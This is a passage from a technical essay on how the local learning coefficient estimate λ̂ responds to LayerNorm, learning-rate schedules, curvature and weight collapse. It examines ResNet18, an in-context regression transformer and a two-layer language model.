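The conjecture may be wrong. It relies on adding a separate constant to each of the m outputs, but LayerNorm removes only a constant that all the outputs share. Adding the same vector to every row of W leaves the normalized output unchanged, which gives d flat directions, and rescaling W gives one more. If there are at least three outputs, no other change to a generic W leaves the normalized output unchanged, whether the inputs are Gaussian or sum to 1. With d = 5 and m = 4, λ would be (20 − 6)/2 = 7 for both kinds of input, so the expected reduction would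 be zero. The measured value is about one standard deviation from zero and more than three from 2.

The table compares the positions of the two layers for inputs that otherwise span all d dimensions. It leaves out learned gains and biases and assumes δ is zero.

| Arrangement | Flat directions in W | Reduction in λ | Does rescaling W preserve the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before W | m | m/2 | No |
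| RMSNorm before W | 0 | 0 | No |
| LayerNorm after W | d + 1 | (d + 1)/2 | Yes |
| RMSNorm after W | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |

### A check during training

Chun's experiments estimate λ only at the end of training. An informal exercise in 2025 tracked λ̂ during the training of a toy model that contained LayerNorm and had sharp drops in its loss. Each large drop coincided with a large rise in λ̂. The person who ran it concluded that λ̂ behaves as expected in such models, but had made no prediction beforehand.

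The result suggests that LayerNorm does not hide the usual response of λ̂ to a sudden improvement. It does not show what caused the response, since curvature and weight norms can also change quickly when the loss drops. The exercise had no known λ to compare with and did not vary the scale of the weights at a fixed checkpoint. The effect of scale would be easy to test on a network with QK-norm by doubling the query and key matrices, leaving everything else alone, and estimating λ̂ again with the same settings. Any difference beyond sampling error and the tiny effect of δ would come from the scale of the weights.

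## An image classifier trained at different learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Networks trained at different rates can end up with different λ̂, and changing the rate partway through training can change λ̂ within a single run. Lau and colleagues measured how λ̂ differed between runs of an image classifier trained at different rates. The available evidence for changes within a run is about curvature rather than λ̂.

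### The ResNet18 experiments

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient for each step from a random batch of images. In each set of experiments, they varied one setting and held the others fixed.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps | Steps between estimates |
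|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Momentum adds part of each step to the next. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum.

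Before each set, a calibration run fixed the sampler settings for every checkpoint in that set. All three sets used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps. Only the last tenth of each chain counted toward the estimate. Each training run had five random seeds.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower λ̂ curves and better test accuracy. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish between them. Repeating the learning rate and batch size runs with a momentum of 0.9 gave similar results. In further runs, a stronger penalty on the squared weight norm also lowered λ̂. Lau and colleagues conclude that all these settings push training toward simpler networks. Since the true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, they rely only on comparisons between similar runs.

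### A simpler solution or lower curvature

The networks with lower estimates may really have a lower λ. Large steps and small batches make training noisier, and noise could push the weights out of regions where they can move in few directions without raising the loss. If λ is lower, singular learning theory gives some reason to expect better test accuracy. Alternatively, these networks may have found the same kind of solution as the others, with the same λ, at places where the loss is less curved.

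The chains were too short for directions of low curvature to contribute fully to λ̂, so a change in curvature could change the estimate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ = n/log n is about 4,620. With γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives a direction of curvature 0.1 almost its full contribution of 1/2, but only if the chain is long enough. By the formula for a chain of finite length, after 3,000 steps a direction of curvature 1 reaches 94% of its full contribution, one of curvature 0.1 reaches 24%, and one of curvature 0.01 reaches only 3%. If the curvature in a direction halved from 0.2 to 0.1, its contribution to λ̂ would drop from 0.21 to 0.12.

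A higher learning rate could lower curvature by taking training further. Once a linear classifier has fitted separable data, its loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. After 30,000 steps, this product is 150 at a rate of 0.005 and 6,000 at a rate of 0.2. If ResNet18 behaved similarly, its loss and curvature would be about 40 times lower at the higher rate, though the loss at either rate would look like zero on a plot. This explanation works less well for batch size, because the runs with different batch sizes all had the same learning rate and number of steps.

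The weight norm could account for all three patterns. Most of ResNet18's weights feed into batch normalization, so the curvature of the loss with respect to them falls as their norm grows. Without weight decay, once this growth exceeds the initial norm, ‖W‖² after a given number of steps is roughly proportional to rG, where r is the learning rate and G is the size of the gradient at norm 1. The curvature is then proportional to 1/(rG). Higher momentum acts like a larger r, and smaller batches increase G because their gradients are noisier.

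The runs with a penalty on the weight norm are evidence against this explanation. A stronger penalty should shrink the normalized weights and raise their curvature, which should raise λ̂, but λ̂ fell. However, it may have fallen without a new mechanism, because the sampler left out the penalty.

Sampler settings were identical within each set, so they cannot explain differences in λ̂ within a set, and five seeds make it unlikely that chance produced such consistent patterns. But Lau and colleagues plotted λ̂ beside test accuracy and training loss, not beside weight norm or curvature. They also compared networks after equal numbers of steps rather than at equal loss, so training passed over the images 32 times with batches of 16 and 2,048 times with batches of 1,024. The results show that optimizer settings affect λ̂, but not whether a lower λ̂ reflects a lower λ or lower curvature.

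### Runs that finish at the same learning rate

A fairer comparison would bring all the networks to the same learning rate and loss before measuring them. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, did this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, though without estimating λ̂. They trained at rates of 0.001, 0.1 or 0.25 for 250 epochs, then set every rate to 0.001. Among the runs with weight decay, the final training loss and weight norm were the same, but the networks that started at large rates had lower test error. The starting rate therefore affected what the networks learned, and a difference in λ̂ between them would not necessarily be an artifact of loss or total weight norm.

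D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that SGD noise acts like an extra penalty on the Jacobian, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's outputs. The penalty is rσ²‖J‖², where σ is the scale of the noise. When a network fits its data perfectly under the loss ½(output − target)², the sum of all the curvatures equals the average of ‖J‖² over the data, so penalizing the Jacobian also penalizes curvature. The two explanations of the ResNet18 results can therefore both be true, because noise could lead training to a different function by favoring regions of low curvature.

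Low curvature does not always come with good test accuracy. When D'Angelo and colleagues increased the product of learning rate and weight decay on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, the Jacobian norm kept falling. Test error was lowest when the product was about 0.005 and rose beyond that. If λ̂ followed curvature, it would keep falling even as test error rose.

The flattening can also persist after the learning rate is lowered. In *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024), small VGG10 image classifiers started at rates of 0.086 or more and later switched to 0.021. Those that had spent longer at the large rate finished with lower sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss), and in most cases lower sharpness went with better accuracy. By then the large rate was no longer limiting curvature, so that limit could not have directly caused the difference.

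The learning rate has a similar effect on language models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each to follow instructions. At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had changed more. Two networks with equal loss may therefore compute their outputs differently.

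### The curvature that a step size allows

Plain gradient descent cannot converge along a direction in which the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate. Along a direction with loss ½hx², a step at learning rate r changes the displacement x to (1 − rh)x. If h is greater than 2/r, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In the ResNet18 experiments, this limit on h is 400 at the lowest learning rate and 10 at the highest.

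*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that training tends to reach this limit. With full-batch gradient descent on three architectures, the sharpness rose to 2/r (usually written 2/η) and then hovered at or just above that value. Training does not diverge, because the instability corrects itself in a cycle. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) describes this cycle in four steps.

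1. The sharpness or the learning rate increases until the sharpness exceeds 2/r.
2. The weights swing back and forth along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss rises.
3. Once the swings are large enough, they carry the weights into a region with lower sharpness.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/r, the swings die down and the loss falls again.

In the simplified model, each step changes the sharpness by r(a − bx²), where a is the rate at which sharpness would change without swings, b is positive, and x is the displacement along the steepest direction. Small swings barely affect the trend, but if sharpness would otherwise rise, swings large enough that bx² exceeds a make it fall.

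With SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, but large steps and small batches keep it lower. The same settings lowered λ̂ in ResNet18. With Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, the limit applies to curvature measured after rescaling each weight by its own step size. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that puts this limit at about 38/r for the usual momentum of 0.9 and little weight decay. This limit does not directly bound the ordinary curvature, which is what affects a plain SGLD sampler.

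### Warmup and decay

Many training runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and end with a decay, in which it falls. Some hold it constant in between. As the rate rises, the limit 2/r falls, so the weights have to reach flatter regions for training to stay stable.

Kalra and Barkeshli found that the way sharpness changes during warmup depends on where the network starts. Standard transformers start in flat regions where the sharpness tends to rise. It soon meets the falling stability limit, and repeated small instabilities then hold it down for the rest of the warmup. Standard ResNets start in sharper regions, and their sharpness falls early in training even without any instability. If the warmup is slow, this decline can keep the sharpness below the limit, but in a fast warmup the limit falls faster than the sharpness, which causes a few separate spikes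 in the loss.

A warmup that is too short can also produce a plateau. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), language models trained with a drastically shortened warmup consistently showed loss spikes and plateaus near the end of warmup. A researcher who divided training into stages by looking for plateaus might mistake such a plateau for a stage of learning.

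Learning rate decay has the opposite effect on the limit, and it also lets the weights settle. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains this with the picture of a river at the bottom of a steep valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move along the river but stay partway up the valley walls. When the rate falls, they descend toward the river, and the loss drops quickly. Part of that drop reflects progress the network had already made.

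Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness throughout the training of a GPT-style transformer, which used learning rate warmup, a constant rate and then decay. Sharpness, rescaled for Adam, fell during warmup, stayed level at the constant rate and rose during decay. They then examined checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, by finding the smallest step along the optimizer's update that would increase the loss. By this measure, sharpness fell rapidly early in training and then rose through the rest of pretraining, as the learning rate decayed. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found the rise during decay in both of the model types it tested, so the rise is not limited to transformers.

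Curvature might increase late in training even without decay, so comparing schedules gives stronger evidence that decay causes the rise. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models of one and eight billion weights with and without decay. The models without decay ended in flatter regions. Their validation loss was higher than the best decayed model's, by 0.071 at one billion weights and 0.127 at eight billion.

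### From curvature to the estimate

Suppose the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the limit 2/r from 20 to 200, and the curvature in every direction rises tenfold. The table gives one direction's contribution to λ̂ before and after. The first two columns use the quadratic formula at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their two networks. The last column uses the settings of the ResNet18 experiments and includes the errors from a 3,000-step chain.

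| Change in curvature | Language model | Regression transformer | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 200 | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

The limit on curvature in the steepest directions has almost no effect on λ̂ at the ResNet18 settings, because each of those directions already contributes about 1/2. The edge of stability therefore cannot by itself explain why λ̂ was lower at higher learning rates. For curvature to explain the difference, it would also have to differ in the many shallower directions, where λ̂ is much more sensitive to it.

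Settling can raise λ̂ even if the curvature stays the same. Take a checkpoint that is partway up a valley wall, at a displacement x from the bottom, so that its loss is too high by ½hx². If the chain is long enough and the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, the sampler slides downhill, as it did in the one-weight classifier, and explores the bottom. The contribution of this direction is then

½ − nβ · ½hx²

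The estimate is too low by nβ times the excess loss, and it recovers when decay removes the excess. With nβ = 4,620, an excess of only 0.001 lowers λ̂ by 4.6. Yano and colleagues found a gap of 0.071 at one billion weights. Removing an excess of that size at the language-model settings (nβ = 21.7) would raise λ̂ by about 1.5. The pull has little effect on this figure if the walls have a curvature of 20 or more.

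This effect could also contribute to the ResNet18 results, since larger steps and smaller batches keep the weights higher up the walls. It should matter mainly before the training loss reaches zero, because the excess loss cannot be greater than the training loss. At a training loss of 0.0001, the effect lowers λ̂ by at most 0.46.

### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure λ̂ across an isolated warmup, decay or cooldown. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) estimates λ̂ every 100 steps in small handwritten-digit classifiers, but reports only one learning rate, 0.001, for its main runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model at a constant learning rate and their regression transformer on a one-cycle schedule, in which the rate changes throughout the run.

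The closest substitute is a measurement by Rofin and colleagues. They added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to all the weights of a language model and measured how far its predictions diverged from the originals. When γ is large enough to dominate, SGLD does nearly the same thing with noise of variance 1/γ, and λ̂ is approximately nβ times the average divergence. In two models trained at a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the divergence was flat until the cooldown began and then rose steeply. A strongly localized λ̂ would probably have done the same. Rofin and colleagues find the timing convincing but acknowledge that it does not prove the cooldown caused the rise.

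Learning rate changes can also confound other measures of training. An informal exercise tracked how far the weights of each attention head moved between checkpoints of small language models, to try to detect when induction heads formed. The movement rose and fell around the right time, but it also did so in a one-layer model, which is too shallow to form induction heads. Much larger changes came later, near five billion training tokens, and the person who ran the exercise thought a known change in the learning rate had probably caused them. This confound is easier to anticipate than the one affecting λ̂, because the size of a weight update depends directly on the learning rate.

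A simple experiment would be to copy a checkpoint from the constant-rate phase, train one copy at the same rate and the other with a decay on the same data, and estimate λ̂ for both at fixed sampler settings. Returning the second copy to the original rate would show whether the change in λ̂ was reversible, as one would expect if it came mostly from settling and curvature. Because the experimenter chooses when the rate drops, they could write down the prediction in advance, which would be unusual in this field. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, studies of the LLC have so far matched changes in λ̂ to known events only after training, and none has predicted a transition before it happened.

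## A regression transformer whose estimate falls late in training

In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, λ̂ fell by 56.4, about a third of its earlier gain, between steps 40,000 and 320,000 of ordinary training, while the loss kept improving slightly. Over the same period many weights went to zero, the weight norm rose and the learning rate passed its peak, so the fall has several possible causes.

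### The task and the five stages

Each training sequence is a regression problem with a hidden vector t of four numbers, eight inputs x of four numbers each, and an output y = t·x + noise for each input, where the noise has variance 0.125. The entries of t and x come from a standard normal distribution. The network reads the inputs and outputs in order and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. To do this well, it has to estimate t from those pairs, which is an example of in-context learning. The loss is the squared error averaged over the eight predictions.

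The best possible predictor is ridge regression, which estimates t as

t̂ = (XᵀX + 0.125·I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs and y holds their outputs, and then predicts t̂·x. With no earlier pairs, t̂ is zero. A network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 4.125.

The network has a 64-dimensional residual stream and two blocks, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Hoogland and colleagues trained its 51,717 weights with Adam for 500,000 steps on 128 million sequences and estimated λ at 190 checkpoints. Plateaus in λ̂ divide the run into five stages.

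| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions shrink toward zero |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning appears |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Predictions for large inputs get worse |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Predictions for large inputs get worse |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

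Repeating the estimates with different random seeds for the sampler gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The small rise in the fifth stage is within that noise, but the fall in the fourth is about ten times the standard deviation.

To test the network on large inputs, Hoogland and colleagues multiplied the variance of x by a factor g. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, predictions got worse for g above about 3, while predictions for unusually large t kept improving. Exact ridge regression would predict well on large inputs, because the noise matters less when x is large, so the network was moving away from ridge regression on these inputs. Training did little to prevent this, because the eight inputs in an ordinary sequence are collectively as large as a typical set at g = 3.2 only about four times in a billion.

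### How a collapse can free weights

Hoogland and colleagues looked inside the network for changes that could explain the fall, and found several parts "collapsing" onto fewer dimensions. In their basic argument, one linear map feeds into a second, which has D outputs. If the rank of the first map drops from r to r′, its output stops varying in r − r′ directions. Each of the D outputs had one weight for each of those directions, so D(r − r′) weights no longer affect the loss. If each had contributed 1/2 to λ, then λ falls by D(r − r′)/2. With 64 outputs and a drop in rank from 5 to 4, λ falls by 32.

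This rule is exact if the first map is frozen. If the first map's weights can also vary, λ may fall by less, because moving them back into the abandoned directions can still raise the loss. The two-layer linear networks with ten units per layer are an extreme case. Their λ is 50 when both matrices are invertible and stays at 50 when the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, although the rule would predict a fall of 50.

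The transformer's token embedding was the first map to lose a dimension. It turns each token of five numbers, one for y and four for x, into a 64-dimensional vector. Toward the end of the second stage, one of its five components shrank until it accounted for 2.9% of the variance in the embedded tokens, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The network had begun to encode inputs and outputs in nearly the same four-dimensional space. The positional embedding, which marks each token's place in the sequence, also lost dimensions and became more aligned with that space.

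The rank did not drop, because the smallest component still has 2.9% of the variance, but a partial collapse can still lower λ̂. If the curvature of a weight in the next layer is proportional to the variance of the activation it reads, the weights that read the smallest component have about 12% of the curvature of the others. At the sampler settings for this network (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), a direction whose curvature dropped from 1 to 0.12 would contribute 0.19 to λ̂ instead of 0.42, although its contribution to λ would remain 1/2.

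The rule also gives an implausibly large fall in λ here. The first attention layer has 192 outputs for its queries, keys and values, so under the rule, losing one dimension of its input would free 192 weights and lower λ by 96, far more than the whole observed fall. The two rises in λ̂ total only 170.4, less than 1% of the 25,858 that λ would be if every weight contributed 1/2. Most weights must therefore have contributed little to λ̂, and freeing them could not lower it by much.

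### LayerNorm and the output weights

The most visible collapse was in the output layer. A final LayerNorm multiplies each of the 64 normalized activations by a gain and adds a bias, and a linear map then multiplies each result by a weight and sums the results to produce the prediction. During the third and fourth stages, a large fraction of these gains and weights went to zero, and the prediction came to depend on a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the estimate, since when a gain and its bias are both zero, the corresponding output weight can take any value without changing the prediction.

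However, the gain itself is still constrained, because moving it away from zero raises the loss unless the output weight is also zero. In general, when a gain that feeds m weights goes to zero, it frees m directions but its own direction stays constrained, so λ falls by at most (m − 1)/2. In the output layer, only one weight per gain affects the loss, because the network discards the other four outputs. The collapse of that layer therefore need not change λ.

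It can still change λ̂. Suppose that one coordinate adds (Wa − c)² to the loss, where c is the best value of the product. Its λ is 1/2 for every c, including zero. At W = a = 1, the estimate is 0.48. At W = a = 0 with c = 0, averaging over the exact posterior gives about 0.13. If all 64 coordinates made this change independently, λ̂ would fall by about 22. That is a substantial part of 56.4, but not the whole of it. (The calculation leaves out weights earlier in the network that write to the abandoned dimensions.)

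The LayerNorm before the first attention layer may matter more. Each of its gains feeds 192 weights, so each gain that vanishes could lower the learning coefficient by up to 95.5. The first to vanish is an exception, because it only replaces a direction that LayerNorm had already made flat. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the collapse spread to this layer in the fourth stage, when most of the fall in λ̂ occurred, and many of its gains came very close to zero. Gains in the layers between it and the output also shrank but generally stayed farther from zero.

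### Attention patterns that stop depending on the input

Several attention heads also settled into fixed patterns, in which a token always attends to the same earlier position, such as the previous token or the previous y, whatever the numbers are. Hoogland and colleagues argue that when a head always ignores some position, a column in its value matrix no longer matters, which lowers the learning coefficient. But the columns of that matrix are activations, which the head computes with weights that all positions share, so ignoring one position does not in itself free any weights.

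Fixed attention is more likely to lower λ̂ through the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends. If a head splits its attention between two positions and gives one a share p, a small change in its scores changes that share in proportion to p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the change in share about 25 times smaller and the curvature, which scales with the square of that change, about 640 times smaller. The curvature is still not zero, so λ need not change.

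Even this effect is probably limited. The patterns hardened mainly for attention from the y-tokens. Attention from the x-tokens uses the same query and key weights and stayed much softer. In the second block, attention from the y-tokens cannot affect the loss, because the network makes its predictions at the x-tokens and no later layer passes information to them from the y-tokens.

Hoogland and colleagues are cautious about all of these explanations. Their arguments require weights to reach exactly zero, and it is unclear how small a weight must be to count as zero. LayerNorm also sits between the linear maps, which complicates the rank rule. They do not know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the estimate, and they do not claim to have shown that the collapse causes any of the decrease.

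### A simpler network or a new mechanism

Whether this fall has a mechanistic cause depends partly on what counts as a new mechanism. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version of the study, describes the stages in which the estimate falls as a form of compression, in which the model discards information and moves toward a simpler algorithm with the same performance. A simpler algorithm would be a new mechanism, but the mechanism would be unchanged if the network carried out the same steps and only stopped using spare dimensions.

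The changed predictions for large inputs and the fixed attention patterns are both evidence that the computation changed. A head that always copies from the previous y has a definite function that it lacked before. But some of these patterns began forming in the second stage, while λ̂ was still rising, and nobody has shown that the network's method of regression differs between steps 40,000 and 320,000.

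Related models give some evidence that the fall does not mark a new method. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained larger versions of the network, with 2.65 million weights, and varied the size of the set from which each sequence drew its t. The trained networks behaved as if they had memorized the set when it held 128 vectors or fewer, and like ridge regression when it held 362 or more. λ̂ fell late in training in all of them, so the fall cannot be a sign of learning either method in particular.

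For some of the smaller sets, λ̂ also rose sharply at about the time the network began to switch from ridge regression to the memorized vectors. The later fall occurred in networks that used different methods. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the same kind of collapse caused this fall, but they did not report the weights that would confirm it. They suggest that the collapse may also hide changes of method in other runs, and propose finding a way to prevent it.

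One could test the compression account by setting the smallest gains at step 320,000 to zero and checking whether the predictions change. Zeroing the same gains at step 40,000 would show whether the network was using them then or whether their later collapse only removed unused parts.

Singular learning theory does not yet explain why the estimate falls this way. At equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favors regions with lower λ, which could favor collapse, but then the posterior would not have concentrated in the region with higher λ first, as Hoogland and colleagues point out. Gradient descent evidently can reach that region first. Hoogland and colleagues leave fully explaining these stages as an open problem.

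### The learning rate peaks during the fall

Hoogland and colleagues list a linear one-cycle schedule with a maximum learning rate of 0.003, in which the rate increases for half of the run. The rate should therefore peak at step 250,000, inside the fourth stage. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used the same kind of schedule for a similar task and also raised the rate until step 250,000 of their 500,000-step runs. Hoogland and colleagues do not connect the schedule with the stages, so the overlap is an inference from their settings.

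If the learning rate started near zero, it was about 0.0005 at step 40,000 and 0.0015 at step 126,000. After peaking, it had fallen to about 0.0022 by step 320,000, when λ̂ stopped falling, and the rate then continued down to nearly zero. This partly fits the expected effects of the learning rate. A rising rate can lower λ̂ by pushing training into flatter regions and by holding the weights above the bottom of a valley, and a falling rate can reverse these effects.

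The second stage is evidence against a simple link between the learning rate and λ̂, because λ̂ rose by 149 while the rate was increasing. This evidence is not decisive, since learning to do regression could have raised λ̂ by more than the schedule lowered it. In the fifth stage, the rate fell by more than two thirds of its peak value, but λ̂ recovered by only 3.56, or 6% of what it had lost. This is harder to reconcile with a reversible effect, so any effect of the schedule would have to be mostly permanent. That is possible, because some image classifiers stayed in flatter regions after a high learning rate had been lowered.

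The loss limits how much the height above the valley floor could have contributed to the fall in λ̂. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) predicts that, with a suitable decay schedule, the excess loss from this height shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. Even if the whole 0.029 drop in loss during the fifth stage came from this settling, the excess at the peak would have been only about 0.04. Multiplying that by nβ gives a reduction in λ̂ of at most 2.7. The prediction is for plain SGD and this network used Adam, but this bound would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for settling to explain the fall. The schedule more plausibly lowered λ̂ through a change in curvature.

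The larger networks partly test whether the fall depends on the learning-rate schedule. Carroll and colleagues increased the learning rate to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then kept it constant until step 150,000. λ̂ still fell, so the fall does not require a one-cycle schedule or a declining rate. However, it may have begun while the rate was rising. Carroll and colleagues place the general downturn close to the steps, between about 15,000 and 30,000, at which networks near the boundary between the two methods performed best on new vectors t. The comparison therefore does not rule out a lasting effect of the increase in learning rate.

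Retraining the small network at a constant learning rate would be a better test. A run takes one to five hours on Google's TPU chips. If the gains still collapsed and λ̂ still fell at about the same loss, the learning rate schedule could not be the main cause.

### Weight decay, norm and curvature

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, cannot have driven the gains to zero, because Hoogland and colleagues did not use it. They also did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They take the collapse without weight decay as evidence that the optimizer or the architecture itself favors simpler solutions. In modular addition, weight decay was hard to rule out as an explanation.

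The weight norm rose during the stages in which λ̂ fell, so a shrinking norm cannot explain the fall. A growing norm could explain it if much of the growth was in the embeddings and the weights that write to the residual stream, because the normalization layers remove their common scale. This group contains 17,856 weights, about a third of the network's total. One could measure the effect on λ̂ by rescaling the group at a single checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues do not report such a test.

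An overall flattening of the loss is also unlikely to explain the fall in λ̂. The trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalues fell together with λ̂ in the first part of the third stage, but from about step 120,000 they rose again while λ̂ fell by another 44.1. Total curvature therefore rose during most of the fall in λ̂. It rose while the learning rate was still increasing, which makes the schedule a less likely cause.

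This comparison does not rule out flattening in the shallow directions that matter most to λ̂. By the quadratic formula, about 176 directions whose curvature fell from 1 to 0.1 would account for the entire fall in the fourth stage while lowering the trace by only 158. A few steep directions could easily offset that decrease in the trace by becoming steeper. The dominance of steep directions could also explain why the Hessian measurements did not show three of the four stage boundaries.

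Sampler error is a less likely cause of the fourth-stage fall. At this network's step size of 0.0003, SGLD overstates the contribution of very steep directions. A direction with curvature 50 would contribute about 0.67, and one with curvature 150 about 2.0. The largest curvatures were rising in the fourth stage, so this error should have raised λ̂. It could have contributed to the smaller fall in the third stage, when the largest curvatures were at first decreasing.

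Other checks by Hoogland and colleagues make it unlikely that the late fall is an accident of sampling or training. The estimates barely changed when they varied the sampler's batch size or enlarged its dataset beyond a certain size. They also tried a version of the loss that fits the theory better, in which each sequence has a random length and counts as a single prediction. The checkpoints' estimates ranked in the same order, and only the last one changed noticeably. They then trained the network from five seeds, with different initial weights and batches, and found the same five stages each time with very little variation. Because the runs differed only in their initial weights and batches, their agreement cannot separate the effects of the collapse from those of the learning rate.

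## A two-layer language model measured on different data

Unlike the regression transformer, which trained on one kind of problem, a language model trains on many kinds of text at once, and some become predictable long before others. Because λ̂ is computed from the average loss over all of them, it can change when their relative influence changes, even if the network learns nothing new about some of them. Hoogland and colleagues' language model is useful for studying this effect because later work estimated λ for a network of the same design on about a dozen other bodies of text.

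### Five stages of training

The network has two layers of eight attention heads each, no feed-forward layers and 3,355,016 weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large text collection. They chose two layers because that is enough for an induction circuit. In this circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer gives each position information about the token before it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. For example, if the name "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model can predict "urs" the next time "D" appears.

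| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | Change in behavior or structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
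| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

Separate measurements support these matches. The model's predictions came closest to the observed frequencies of token pairs near step 900. Setting the positional embedding to zero barely changed the loss before that step but raised it afterwards. In the fourth stage, two second-layer heads began attending to the token after an earlier match, and predictions late in a text improved relative to those near its start.

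The stage boundaries do not mark exactly when each mechanism begins. During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit had already started to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The size of a change in λ̂ is also a poor guide to how interesting the new mechanism is. The rise in λ̂ while the model learned token pairs was almost four times its net rise over the two stages in which the induction circuit formed. As in modular addition, a large table can take more information to store than one general rule.

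The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so a learning rate schedule cannot have caused any of these changes. Weight decay could have contributed. At a strength of 0.05, it shrinks each weight by 0.005% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 14,000 steps. Decay could shrink such a weight by at most 10% over the third stage, but by about 80% over the longer fifth stage.

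### Changes that remain unexplained

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the small fall in the third stage may come from interaction between heads, and recommend further study. They found the first four stages in all five training runs, so the fall is unlikely to be an accident of one initialization. It is still small enough to have many possible causes. For example, at this network's sampler settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), a decrease of about 14 in total curvature, spread over shallow directions, would account for all of it.

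In the fifth stage, λ̂ rose slightly and none of the researchers' measurements changed significantly. In three of the five runs, the plateau procedure split this stage in two. They draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy late in training.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, whose λ̂ dropped between steps 400 and 900 for reasons they did not closely investigate. Like the two-layer model, it came closest to the token-pair frequencies at step 900. They note that a visible bump in the loss followed this drop, as happened after the two-layer model's third-stage drop.

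Sampler error could explain the one-layer result. The one-layer estimates used γ = 300 and a step size of 0.003, both three times the values for the two-layer model. With these settings, SGLD diverges along a quadratic direction once the curvature exceeds about 48, compared with about 180 for the two-layer model. If a direction's curvature fell from 30 to 15, its contribution to λ̂ would fall from 1.19 to 0.49, although its contribution to λ would stay at 1/2. Repeating the estimates with a smaller step size would test this explanation. Alternatively, the most common token pairs may have become predictable by then and were contributing less curvature.

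### Splitting the estimate by data

Suppose that the evaluation text contains several groups of tokens and that group k makes up a share pₖ of it. The average loss is then L(w) = Σ pₖLₖ(w), where Lₖ is the average loss within the group. Substituting this into the estimator gives

λ̂ = Σ pₖ · nβ( E[Lₖ(w)] − Lₖ(w*) )

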